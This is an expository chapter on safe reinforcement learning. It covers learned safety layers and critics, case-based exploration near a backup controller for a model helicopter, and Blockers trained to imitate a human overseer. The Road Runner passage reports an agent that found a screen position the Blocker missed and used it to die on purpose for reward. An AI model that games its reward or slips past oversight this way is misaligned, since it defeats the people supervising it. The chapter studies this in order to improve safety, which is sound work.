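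Finding such a limit for every state is difficult. *Safety Filters for Black-Box Dynamical Systems by Learning Discriminating Hyperplanes* (Lavanakul, Choi and colleagues, 2024) trains a neural network on sampled trajectories to produce the limit, without using the system's equations. One version needs a set of states already verified as safe to remain in, while the other uses reinforcement learning and doesn't need that set. Both assume that, in any given state, the action has a linear effect on the system's motion.

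Eisele and colleagues developed this second version further. Their filter, which learns inside dynamics models, also sets one linear limit per state. On the cart with a pole, it had at most one real failure in each of ten training runs. However, the agent again needs a model of the whole next state, which the original safety layer was designed to avoid. On the two-legged walker, which has 17 state dimensions, performance stopped improving, probably because the agent had trouble extending the region where its models were reliable.

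*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) describes a safety layer that looks ahead without predicting the states in between. Five neural networks estimate whether a simulated four-legged robot will stay upright for a set number of steps after a given action. The layer gives more weight to the pessimistic estimates and calculates how they change with the action. It then applies nearly the same correction as Dalal's layer, but makes it slightly weaker when the networks disagree.

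The agent trained on flat ground and then faced uneven terrain and sudden pushes. It completed more runs than both an agent with no safety layer and one whose layer looked only one step ahead. Looking 25 steps ahead, or half a second, worked best. At 50 steps, the networks were harder to train and often too conservative, and in some cases the robot also fell more often.

Ju and colleagues also tried a version that used the standard simulator to predict the next state and judged how safe that state was. Under strong pushes on uneven ground, the simulator no longer matched the robot's actual motion. At one point, the safety value for the predicted state dropped to about 0.5 while the value for the actual next state stayed close to 1, so the layer made unnecessary corrections. The version that judged actions directly was more reliable here, but the simulator version did better when frequent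 random noise disturbed the actions.

Learning to judge actions directly takes many examples of falls. As the robot improves, it falls less often, and the networks could become worse at recognizing falls. Ju and colleagues therefore store the steps that led to falls separately and draw 80% of each training batch from them.

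## Safety critics: learning the risk of failure from experience

Ju and colleagues trained networks for their four-legged robot that form a safety critic, a learned estimate of future failure. The idea goes back to Geibel and Wysotzki. Their agent had no dynamics model and learned the risk of each action from its own transitions and labels marking the failure states.

### How averages replace the transition probabilities

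Suppose a run ends at the first failure. With a discount factor added, Geibel and Wysotzki's formula for the risk of action $a$ in state $s$ is

$$Q(s,a)=\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s').$$

Here $V(s')$ is 1 if $s'$ is a failure state, and otherwise the average of $Q(s',a')$ over the actions $a'$ the policy may choose there. If the discount factor $\gamma$ is 1, $Q$ is the probability of ever failing. The equation is recursive because the risk of one action depends on the risk of the next action.

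The transition probability $P(s'\mid s,a)$ is the weight of each successor state in the sum. An agent that does not know these weights can take the action many times and average $V$ over the successors that actually occur. A successor with a probability of 10% turns up in about a tenth of the tries, so it gets about a tenth of the weight. After each transition, the agent moves its estimate a little towards the value it has just observed:

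$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a)+\alpha\,\gamma\,V(s').$$

Suppose a robot has to cross two icy patches. It has a 10% chance of falling on the first and, if it gets that far, a 20% chance of falling on the second. With $\gamma=1$, the total risk is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 28%.

The robot starts without these figures. In 1,000 attempts, it falls about 100 times on the first patch, reaches the second about 900 times, and falls there about 180 times. Its risk estimate for the second patch settles near 180/900, or 0.2. For the first patch, it averages a value of 1 for each of the 100 falls there and 0.2 for each of the 900 times it reaches the second patch, which gives 0.28. The robot falls about 280 times while learning these estimates.

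A robot with a camera or dozens of joints almost never meets the same state twice, so a neural network averages across similar states and actions by minimising the squared difference between its estimate and $\gamma V(s')$.

### Safety Q-functions

Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (*Learning to be Safe*, 2020) let the agent fail where failure does little harm, for example in a simulator or while a robot moves slowly with a person nearby. They call the resulting critic a safety Q-function. In a second phase, the critic protects the agent while the agent learns a harder task.

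At each step of the second phase, the agent samples several candidate actions from its policy and discards those whose estimated risk exceeds a limit. If none remain, it takes the candidate with the lowest risk. During pre-training, it prefers actions just below the limit, because the critic learns the most from them about the boundary between safe and unsafe actions.

The risk of an action also depends on what the agent does afterwards. If the data come from an early, poorly trained policy, even a careful action looks dangerous because of the mistakes that followed it. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore train the critic on recent runs in which the critic was already filtering the agent's actions.

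The discount factor $\gamma$ limits the critic's effective horizon. By default, $\gamma$ is 0.7 and the risk limit is 0.1. A failure that is certain to happen six steps later has a value of $0.7^6$, or 0.118, so the filter rejects the action. At seven steps the value falls to 0.082, and the filter allows it.

All three test tasks were simulated:

- An agent had to reach a goal beyond two lava pits, either over a narrow bridge between them or by a longer way round. It fell in about 1% of cases while learning. With a risk limit of 0.05 it took the long way, and with 0.2 it took the bridge.
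- A four-legged robot learned to run at 0.4 metres per second after pre-training at 0.3. It fell about 5% of the time, and about three times as often without the critic.
- A robot hand learned to turn a cube further than in pre-training. It dropped the cube less often than with any other method, but an agent without the critic became better at the task.

The fall rates cover only the second phase. The four-legged robot had already taken 500,000 steps in pre-training, where falls were allowed.

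Srinivasan and colleagues also prove that the agent stays within its risk limit throughout the second phase. The proof assumes that the critic is exact, that pre-training covered every state and action the agent will later meet, and that a safe action always exists. It also assumes that any step that can lead into a failure state does so with a probability above the limit. This last assumption excludes rare accidents, which are the hardest to learn about.

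### Recovery RL

In *Recovery RL*, Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020) cause the first failures on purpose. In the navigation tasks, a simple program steers the agent into the nearest obstacle. In a task where a gripper must lift one block from a group, the program guides it to the block and adds random movements that are likely to topple the others. The critic and a recovery policy train on records of these runs before the agent starts to learn the task.

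The agent then has a task policy, trained only to earn reward, and a recovery policy, trained only to reduce the risk. If the critic estimates that the task policy's proposed action has a risk above a threshold, the recovery policy acts instead.

When that happens, the agent trains the task policy as if the action that policy proposed had produced the outcome, so the policy learns that dangerous proposals lead to a detour. Without this relabelling, the task policy would associate the outcome with an action it never proposed, and could keep proposing the same dangerous action. In the experiments, an agent without relabelling rarely completed the task.

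Thananjeyan and colleagues measure success by the number of completed tasks per violation. In six simulated tasks, their method's ratio was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method. The ratio was 3 times as high on a physical surgical robot arm that had to reach a target past obstacles using a camera image, but this figure is less certain because it comes from only three runs per method.

Without pre-training on the deliberate failures, the results on the block task were much worse. Freezing the critic and recovery policy after pre-training reduced performance less. The main experiments on this task used 20,000 recorded transitions, but 1,000 were enough for good performance.

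In the block tasks, the method worked well only if the recovery policy planned its actions with a learned dynamics model. Thananjeyan and colleagues suspect that planning made up for errors in the critic. So an agent that can recognise danger without a model may still need one to escape it.

In most tasks, the recovery policy was already active when a violation occurred, so the critic had detected the danger but the recovery policy could not avert it. A higher discount factor carries more information about distant failures, but if it is too high, the estimated risk spreads across the whole maze and no longer separates safe places from unsafe ones.

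### A limit on the average permits individual failures

Recovery RL treats its task as a constrained Markov decision process, the standard framework for much of safe reinforcement learning. Each step has a cost $c(s,a)$ as well as a reward. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return among those that satisfy

$$E_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma_c^t\,c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le d.$$

If a failure has a cost of 1 and ends the run, and $\gamma_c$ is 1, the expected total cost is the probability of failure. A limit of $d=0.05$ then allows one run in twenty to fail.

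When runs continue after a violation, an average can hide larger differences between runs. If 99 runs have zero cost and one has a cost of 1,000, the average is 10, the same as if every run had a cost of 10. Both cases satisfy a limit of 10 on the average cost.

*PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) gives a small example in which the average cost must not exceed 0.5. The best permitted policy tosses a coin to choose between a rewarding but costly action and a harmless one. Its average cost is exactly 0.5, but some runs exceed the limit. A strict shield would block the costly action altogether, so the agent would lose the reward.

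The difference disappears only when the limit is zero. Costs cannot be negative, so an average of zero means the probability of any cost is zero.

### What a clean record proves

The main objection to safety critics is that they need examples of failure. An action that causes a failure once in 1,000 tries has a 90% chance of causing none in 100. If its successor states also look safe, the critic will estimate the risk as about zero. *Arrive and Survive* (2026) describes agents that learn to reach goals from a single bit of safety information, which records whether a run ended in failure. Part of its method counts any stretch without an observed failure as survived.

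It takes many clean tries to establish that a failure rate is low. If the true rate is $p$, the chance that $n$ independent tries all succeed is $(1-p)^n$. To rule out a rate of $p$ or more with 95% confidence, this chance must be no more than 0.05, so

$$n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}\approx\frac{3}{p}.$$

Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1% takes 299 independent tries without a failure. For 0.1% it takes 2,995, and for one in a million about three million.

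The calculation also assumes that the policy and the conditions stay the same. A learning agent keeps changing its policy, so the absence of failures last week is only indirect evidence about what it will do today.

One solution is to collect the failures elsewhere, as both 2020 methods do. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) compares this with training the critic during the task. Its critic assesses "options", actions that last several steps, in a simulated journey that must avoid a military zone and, during school hours, a school. With a pre-trained critic, the agent committed almost no violations. It committed some when the critic learned during the task, but 87% and 83% fewer than with the two other methods that reliably solved the task.

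Pre-training helps only with the kinds of failure it includes. A critic that has learned from collisions with walls knows nothing about ice.

### When one failure is enough

In *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty*, Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021) reply that an agent that tolerates no risk doesn't need to estimate it. Their agent receives a damage signal $d$ of 0 or 1. A state-action pair is unsafe if some chance of damage remains whatever the agent does afterwards. This definition is as strict as the 2008 definitions of fatal and supercritical actions.

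One damaging transition is then enough evidence, because it proves that the risk is above zero, whereas telling a 1% risk from a 2% risk takes thousands of tries.

The agent begins by treating every pair as safe and gives each a value $B(s,a)$ of 0. After each transition it updates

$$B(s,a)\leftarrow B(s,a)+\log(1-d)+\max_{a'}B(s',a').$$

The term $\log(1-d)$ is 0 if the transition does no damage and minus infinity if it does, which rules out the state-action pair. The last term also rules out a pair that leads to a state where the agent has already ruled out every action. This is the same backward marking that a shield performs, but it uses observed transitions instead of a given model. The agent never rules out a safe pair and never retries a pair it has ruled out.

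Castellano and colleagues prove that the agent finds all the unsafe pairs in a finite expected number of tries $T$:

$$E[T]\le(L+1)\,\frac{|S||A|}{\rho}\,\log(|S||A|+1).$$

Here $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, $\rho$ is a lower bound on every nonzero transition probability, and $L$ is the longest delay before damage can show that an action was unsafe. With 1,000 states, four actions, $\rho=0.01$ and $L=10$, the bound is about 36 million tries. Castellano and colleagues describe the bound as loose, which means far fewer tries may be enough.

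The statistical problem remains because the theorem's bound is proportional to $1/\rho$. Rare damage still takes a long time to appear, and an agent that does not know $\rho$ cannot tell when it has found everything. The theorem also assumes that the agent can try any action in any state, as in a simulator. Castellano and colleagues acknowledge that damage during training is unavoidable without a model.

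Zero tolerance also makes the learning fast. In a simpler problem with no states, an agent chooses among machines and may accept those that do damage up to 10% of the time. One accident no longer proves that a machine is unacceptable, so the agent must run a statistical test on each. If it wants at most a 5% chance of rejecting a machine whose true damage rate is 5% or less, the proven upper limit on the average number of tries needed to detect an unacceptable machine is 146, and more than a tenth of those tries do damage.

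In the main experiment, a simulated robot moved at constant speed around a square room with an obstacle in the middle. It first learned which state-action pairs were unsafe by choosing randomly among the actions it hadn't ruled out, then learned to reach a goal in one corner. In tests, all 100 of its trajectories reached the goal, compared with 49 out of 100 for ordinary Q-learning after 50,000 training episodes. The robot also kept further from the obstacle than it did with Q-learning.

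The comparison leaves out the training needed to learn what was unsafe. That stage took two million episodes and was 40 times as long as the ordinary agent's training. Each episode ended after 100 steps or at the first collision.

### ProSh: a guarantee that depends on the critic's accuracy

ProSh, the method in *PROSH*, keeps the limit on average cost but applies it at every step. The agent carries a risk budget, which starts at or below the limit $d$. For each action, its policy proposes a probability and the budget the agent will have if it takes that action. Each proposed budget must be at least the critic's estimate of the lowest possible future cost after that action. If the average of the proposed budgets exceeds the agent's current budget, the shield shifts some probability to the safest action.

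Suppose the agent has a budget of 0.3 and its policy selects an action with an expected cost of 0.5, while the safest action has an expected cost of 0.1. Ignoring discounting, the shield lets the agent take the risky action half the time, so the average cost is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.3. As in any constrained Markov decision process, a particular run may still go over the budget.

The interval shields described earlier also used a budget, but they needed bounds on the transition probabilities. ProSh relies on a learned critic instead, so its guarantee includes the critic's error. If the budget starts at $x_0$ and is large enough to cover the critic's lowest cost estimate, the expected cost is at most

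$$x_0+\frac{2\Delta}{1-\gamma_c},$$

where $\Delta$ is the critic's largest error over all states and actions. With $\gamma_c=0.99$ and a largest error of just 0.05, the second term is 10. Four of the six test tasks had a cost limit of 10, so an error of this size would allow twice the intended cost.

The bound also holds during training, but the error may be large at first, and the agent cannot measure it directly. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues list cases in which the error shrinks to zero. When the critic is a simple table, for example, this requires the agent to explore sufficiently, which includes trying dangerous actions. They suggest starting with a smaller budget to leave a margin for the error.

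The experiments used six simulated tasks with three runs each:

- In two running tasks with a speed limit, ProSh stayed below the cost limit throughout training.
- In two tasks that involved circling inside a boundary, it did so after a short initial period.
- In two tasks that involved reaching a goal among hazards, its average cost was below the limit of 5, but not every run was. The one method that always respected the limit here earned almost no reward.

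*PROSH* also proves that the shield need not cost the agent any reward once the critic is accurate, but only for deterministic environments.

### Raising the threshold

Sue, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter*, allow for errors in the critic by making the filter stricter. Their critic learns from a safety reward that is positive in safe states and ends with a penalty when the system enters a failure state. At step $t$, the penalty is

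$$\frac{1}{\gamma^t(1-\gamma)}.$$

The penalty grows over time to cancel discounting. At $\gamma=0.99$, it is 273 at step 100 and about 15,200 at step 500. If the critic is exact, recoverable states therefore have positive values and unrecoverable states have negative ones, no matter how long failure takes. Thomas and colleagues, by contrast, had to assume a maximum number of steps $H$ to set their fixed penalty.

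In theory, the filter should replace an action when the action's value is zero or less. A learned critic is never exact, so Sue and colleagues raise this threshold. In a simulation of a car steering round an obstacle, a threshold of about 67 prevented all violations. The car also earned more task reward than with any other method that had no violations. A filter trained in simulation then kept a real soft robotic limb within a set region.

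They found the threshold for the car by trying different settings. This is harmless in a simulator, but on a real machine, trying a value that is too low could cause an accident.

### Earlier warning of a fall

Ju and colleagues' critic learns from labels assigned after each run, rather than from the recursive equation. A step is labeled safe if the robot did not fall within the next $H$ steps, and unsafe otherwise. Unsafe steps further from the fall have less weight because their connection with it is less certain. For example, a step 20 steps before a fall has a weight of $0.95^{20}$, or about 0.36.

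They compared the critic with SafeFall, an earlier method that predicts falls so that a humanoid robot can switch to a protective way of falling. A safety layer needs an earlier warning than SafeFall does, because it has to prevent the fall. The table shows the results when the simulated four-legged robot received random pushes.

| Measure | Flat ground: Ju / SafeFall | Uneven ground: Ju / SafeFall |
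|---|---|---|
| Average warning before a fall, in steps | 30 / 12 | 25 / 17 |
| Unsafe episodes judged safe | 8% / 17% | 18% / 25% |
| Safe episodes judged unsafe | 7% / 2% | 6% / 1% |

At 50 steps per second, the new critic's warning on flat ground came 0.6 seconds before the fall, compared with 0.24 seconds for SafeFall. The new critic missed fewer falls but raised more false alarms.

The error rates should be treated with some caution because Ju and colleagues also report that both methods judged only about 62% of episodes correctly on flat ground, which is hard to reconcile with errors this small. They list a horizon of 5 steps in their settings, but 25 worked best when they compared horizons, so it is unclear which horizon produced the table.

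All these tests took place in simulation. Ju and colleagues propose refining the critic with data from a real robot, which would have to fall at least occasionally to provide new examples of failure.

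## A model helicopter: staying close to what a safe controller has already done

A safety critic has to learn from failures, and a single failure may destroy a model helicopter. But there is often already a simple controller that keeps the helicopter in the air, even if it hovers badly. García and Fernández (2012), in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, let an agent explore only close to what such a controller has already done. The agent treats a state as risky if it is unlike any state in the agent's memory, rather than by predicting where its actions lead. In risky states, the controller takes over as a backup policy.

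### Known and unknown states

The agent's memory is called a case base, $B$. Each case $(s_i, a_i, V(s_i))$ consists of a state, the action to take there and an estimate of the return that follows. To judge a new state $s$, the agent finds the nearest stored state by ordinary straight-line distance:

$$d(s)=\min_i\sqrt{\sum_j (s_j-s_{i,j})^2}.$$

The state is known if this distance is within a threshold $\theta$, and unknown otherwise. The risk function is 0 for known states and 1 for unknown ones.

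Suppose a helicopter's state is its sideways distance from the target in metres and its sideways speed in metres per second. The threshold is 0.5, and the memory holds three cases.

| Case | Distance from target | Speed | Stored action |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | Stay level |
| B | 1 | 0 | Tilt back by 2° |
| C | 1 | 1 | Tilt back by 5° |

The nearest case to the state (1.2, 0.3) is B, at a distance of $\sqrt{0.2^2+0.3^2}=0.36$, so the state is known and the agent tilts by about 2°. The state (1.6, 0.5) is 0.78 from both B and C, so it is unknown, and the old controller flies the helicopter until it returns to a known state.

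García and Fernández set $\theta$ to the average distance between consecutive states while the controller is running. A state therefore counts as known if it is no further from a stored case than the system typically moves in one step.

### Copying the controller, then varying it

The method, PI-SRL, has two steps. In the first, the agent learns to imitate the controller. The agent's memory starts empty, so the controller chooses every action at first. Each time the controller acts in an unknown state, the agent stores the state and action as a case. In known states, the agent repeats the action from the nearest case. If the memory grows too large, the agent deletes the cases it uses least.

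Only recording what the controller did worked much worse. After 100 flights and 600,000 stored cases, the imitator still crashed constantly. García and Fernández think small copying errors added up until the helicopter reached states that no recording covered. In PI-SRL, the controller takes over in such states, and the agent records what the controller does. With a limit of 49,735 cases, the agent flew without crashing, although it hovered slightly worse than the controller.

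In the second step, the agent tries to improve on the controller. In known states, it adds random noise drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the stored action. In unknown states, the controller still acts. García and Fernández call $\sigma$ the risk parameter because more noise makes the agent more likely to leave the known states.

The agent learns only from runs whose total reward comes within 5% of the best so far. If the best flight scored −13,940, a flight must score above −14,637 to count. After such a run, the agent replaces a stored action with the noisy one if

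$$r+\gamma V(s')-V(s)>0,$$

which means that the noisy action turned out better than expected. It also stores what the controller did in unknown states, so the known region grows. As the agent deletes old cases, the region can also move. In a car-parking task, the controller drove the long way round an obstacle. The agent first shortened this route, then found a better one on the other side and eventually forgot the original.

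### More noise, better results and more failures

The main test was a simulated helicopter with 12 state variables, four controls and wind. A flight lasted 6,000 steps unless the helicopter crashed. It crashed if, for example, it drifted more than 20 metres from the target or tilted more than 30 degrees. In another task, the agent ran a company in the business simulator SIMBA against five programmed competitors. At each of 52 steps, it set ten quantities, such as prices and advertising budgets. The company went bankrupt if losses exceeded 10% of net assets.

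The table gives averages over ten runs. Helicopter rewards are negative, so totals closer to zero are better.

| Task | Noise $\sigma$ | Failures | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helicopter, 5,000 flights | 0 or 0.00009 | 0 | Below −180 million |
| | 0.0009 | 0 | −180 million |
| | 0.009 | Few | −75.7 million |
| | 0.09 | More | No improvement |
| Company, 100 runs | 0, 0.9 or 9 | 0 | Below 6,694 |
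| | 90 | Few | 6,694 |
| | 900 | More | Lower |
| Car parking, 500 attempts | 0.0009 | 0 | Slightly above the copied controller |
| | 0.09 | 78.8 | 3,053 |
| | 0.9 | Many more | Lower |

The original helicopter controller averaged a total reward of −78,036 per flight. With the noise $\sigma$ at 0.0009, the agent averaged about −36,000 without crashing. Raising $\sigma$ to 0.009 improved the average to about −15,100 but caused some crashes. In the parking task, the best total reward came with a collision in about one in six attempts.

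García and Fernández compared PI-SRL with two other methods. The first, an evolutionary method that had won a 2009 competition on the helicopter task, starts with neural networks that imitate safe controllers and makes small random changes to them. It scored slightly better than PI-SRL, with a total of −71.3 million, but crashed significantly more often. The second was Geibel and Wysotzki's risk-learning method, adapted to continuous actions. It started from the same copied controller, but at the 0.009 noise level it had more crashes and lower rewards than PI-SRL, however much weight it gave to risk.

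PI-SRL still learned to hover almost optimally when its initial memory held a policy that crashed occasionally, though it crashed more during learning than it did with a better starting policy. When the initial policy crashed on nearly every flight, the agent improved somewhat and then stopped improving. Most of the crashes came early in both cases.

### Is familiarity better than a list of failures?

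García and Fernández object, as they do in their later survey, that learning the risk of failure requires repeated failures. They also object that Hans and colleagues tie risk to reward. More generally, they write that earlier methods assume known dynamics, allow failures during exploration, or cannot handle large continuous problems.

Their experiments support the first objection. On the helicopter task, the agent that learned risk needed about 3,000 flights before it crashed much less often. In the business simulator, it encountered too few bankruptcies to learn the risk. But this problem comes from learning from failures, which the definition doesn't require. A shield that is given a transition model uses the same kind of list without visiting any failure state.

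The criticism applies less well to the work of Hans and colleagues, because their agent didn't know the turbine's equations and caused no damage. The complaint about size is fair, but the link to reward is easy to remove, as SafeAdapt later showed.

PI-SRL also uses some information about failures. A crash brings a large negative reward, so once the agent has had a good flight, a crashed one doesn't change its memory. The designer is also supposed to raise the noise gradually until the policy is good enough or the damage is too great, which requires recognising damage. The advantage of PI-SRL is that the agent can judge a state without a description of failure or a forecast.

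### Familiar but dangerous

An unfamiliar state may be harmless. In the parking task, the better route was unfamiliar at first, and the agent would not have found it without adding noise. A method that treats every unfamiliar state as dangerous can improve only in small steps, and it needs a controller to fall back on at each step.

Which states count as safe also depends on the distance measure. In the example above, being 0.4 metres further out and moving 0.4 metres per second faster are equally unfamiliar. If the designer records speed in kilometres per hour instead, the difference in speed becomes 1.44, while the difference in position stays at 0.4. Any threshold large enough to allow that change in speed also allows a position 1.4 metres further out.

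A familiar state can also be dangerous. García and Fernández assume that the known region contains no failure states, but the distance formula doesn't ensure this. If a mast stood 1.4 metres from the target, a helicopter touching the mast at zero speed would be only 0.4 from case B, and the agent would class the state as known. García and Fernández acknowledge that failures are unavoidable where the edge of the known region meets the failure states.

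Changing conditions cause a similar problem. One parking experiment tripled the random error in the steering after the agent had copied the controller. The car then kept colliding even with $\sigma$ at 0. The memory had been safe with the smaller error, but neither its copied actions nor the old controller was good enough for the larger one.

Finally, the controller must be able to recover when it takes over. *Probabilistic Policy Reuse for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2019) points out that the 0-or-1 rule may call the controller too late. A helicopter that has just crossed the threshold may already be too close to crashing to recover.

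Their solution is to bring in the controller with a probability that rises smoothly with distance:

$$\varrho(s)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-k(d(s)/\theta-1)-1}}.$$

(In the paper, the final −1 has the opposite sign, but the version here matches the paper's description of a curve shifted towards shorter distances.) A larger $k$ makes the curve rise more steeply. At $k=6$, the controller acts less than 1% of the time in a state identical to a stored one, 34% of the time in the state (1.2, 0.3) from the example, and 73% of the time exactly at the threshold.

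The new method, PR-SRL, also skips the separate imitation step. It begins with an empty memory and improves on the controller from the start. With $k$ at 1, 3 or 6, it caused no helicopter crashes in ten runs of 5,000 flights each, and no bankruptcies in the business simulator. At $k=6$ it earned about as much reward as PI-SRL, but at $k=12$ failures began to appear. The recommended procedure is to start with a small $k$ and increase it until performance is good enough, but on a real helicopter the first sign that $k$ is too large could be a crash.

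García and Fernández also tested the agent with bad controllers to fall back on. When the controller crashed occasionally, PR-SRL still learned to hover almost optimally but could not avoid every crash. When it crashed constantly, both PR-SRL and PI-SRL performed much worse. PR-SRL still crashed far less often than PI-SRL, and less often than the controllers.

In *Safe reinforcement learning using risk mapping by similarity* (2019), the agent estimates the risk of a newly discovered state from its similarity to states already known to be risky. It therefore needs examples of dangerous states rather than safe ones.

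### A person who vetoes actions

A person may be able to recognise a dangerous action even where no safe controller exists. In *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017), a human watched an agent learn to play Atari games and could replace a dangerous action with a safe one before it took effect. The agent was penalised for proposing any action the human blocked. The human needs neither a written definition of failure nor a dynamics model, but has to foresee what each action would do.

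Nobody can watch an agent for millions of steps, so the researchers trained a neural network, the Blocker, to imitate the human's decisions. Each training example contained a game image, the proposed action and a label for whether the human had blocked it. After four and a half hours the human stopped and the Blocker took over permanently.

Saunders and colleagues defined a "catastrophe" for each of three games: moving the paddle near the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting the agent's own barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level in Road Runner. All of these could be avoided at the last moment, so the human overseer only had to notice when one was imminent. If the decisive mistake comes hundreds of frames earlier, as it often does when a player loses a point in Pong, a human would have to understand the game much better to block it.

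In Pong and Space Invaders, the agents learned to play well without any catastrophes. For Pong, 120 labelled catastrophes were enough. The same Pong Blocker also worked with other agents, including one that had previously earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone.

The Blocker has to stay on after training. Saunders and colleagues also tested agents that received a large penalty for causing a catastrophe but could still cause one, and these agents never stopped causing catastrophes. The Pong agent with a Blocker kept attempting a catastrophic action in about 1% of games even after it had mastered the game. The attempts stopped only when the researchers turned off both learning and random action choice. The agent probably forgets the danger because, once it avoids it, it no longer gets examples of how bad it is.

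### The corner of the screen

Road Runner, in which a bird runs from a coyote, was harder. An agent can score more by dying at the right moment, because it then repeats part of the easy first level. The Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It ran along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the coyote to kill it. The Blocker did not detect the danger, presumably because this position looked unlike those in its training data.

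The agent explored at random, with no intent to deceive, and the reward reinforced whatever got past the Blocker. Training thus amounted to a search for the Blocker's mistakes, much as planning can become a search for a world model's errors.

Errors in the human's labels were also partly responsible. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting some of them in the 20,000 labelled frames, then retrained the Blocker. The death rate fell from one in 500 frames to one in 10,000, compared with one in 200 for an agent without oversight.

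García and Fernández's rule might have helped here, since it would have sent the agent back to its teacher in any position unlike those in its memory. Saunders and colleagues suggest a similar approach as future work, in which the human could rest while the agent is in familiar states and return when it approaches new ones. But the program that decides when to call the human must then never miss a new kind of danger.

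### The cost of watching

The time a human has to spend is

$$C=t\times\rho\times N,$$

where $t$ is the time per observation, $N$ is the number of catastrophes the Blocker needs to see, and $\rho$ is the number of observations for each catastrophe. In Pong, the human took 0.8 seconds per observation and saw an attempted catastrophe once in 166 observations. The total for 120 catastrophes is $0.8\times166\times120$ seconds, or about four and a half hours.

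Collecting examples of catastrophes takes much longer if the agent already rarely attempts them. Once the Pong agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, it attempted a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 observations. At that rate, collecting 120 examples would take about 110 days. Saunders and colleagues therefore propose looking for catastrophes deliberately at the start, while the human is there to block them. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms, an agent might need 100 million frames to reach all the ledges it could fall from, and they estimate that a human would need at least a year to watch them.

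Later methods with human intervention still generally leave the operator to monitor the system and time the interventions, according to *UniIntervene++* (2026). The paper's method trains a second agent to decide when to intervene, what to do and when to return control. A human can still take over if that agent fails.

### Filters learned from safe demonstrations

A filter can also learn from recordings of experts, so no expert has to supervise the agent's training. Fiorino (2026), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning Training through Transformers Filtering*, trains a transformer, the kind of neural network behind large language models, on sequences of safe expert behaviour. The transformer then restricts a new agent to actions that fit the learned behaviour. Neither the agent nor the filter needs a dynamics model or a written safety rule.

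Fiorino tested the filter in two simulations. In a navigation task on a five-by-five grid, where the result of every action was certain, the filter eliminated unsafe steps during training. In a simulator of type 1 diabetes, where the agent controlled insulin and the results were partly random, the filter greatly reduced the number of unsafe blood sugar states but did not eliminate them. It did not lower the agent's reward in either task.

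The grid result is encouraging but easy to achieve, since a small set of demonstrations can cover 25 squares. In a larger environment, an action may be missing from the recordings because it is dangerous or because the experts did not need it, and we cannot tell which from safe demonstrations alone.

Stronger guarantees again require a model. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) notes that demonstrations can be used to learn a control barrier function, a mathematical condition that keeps a system within a safe set, if the true dynamics and their Lipschitz constants are known. Its own filter learns a world model from robot recordings of any quality, along with a classifier that recognises failures, and uses the model to compute which actions can still avoid them. It does not need the true dynamics, their Lipschitz constants or demonstrations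 of safe behaviour.
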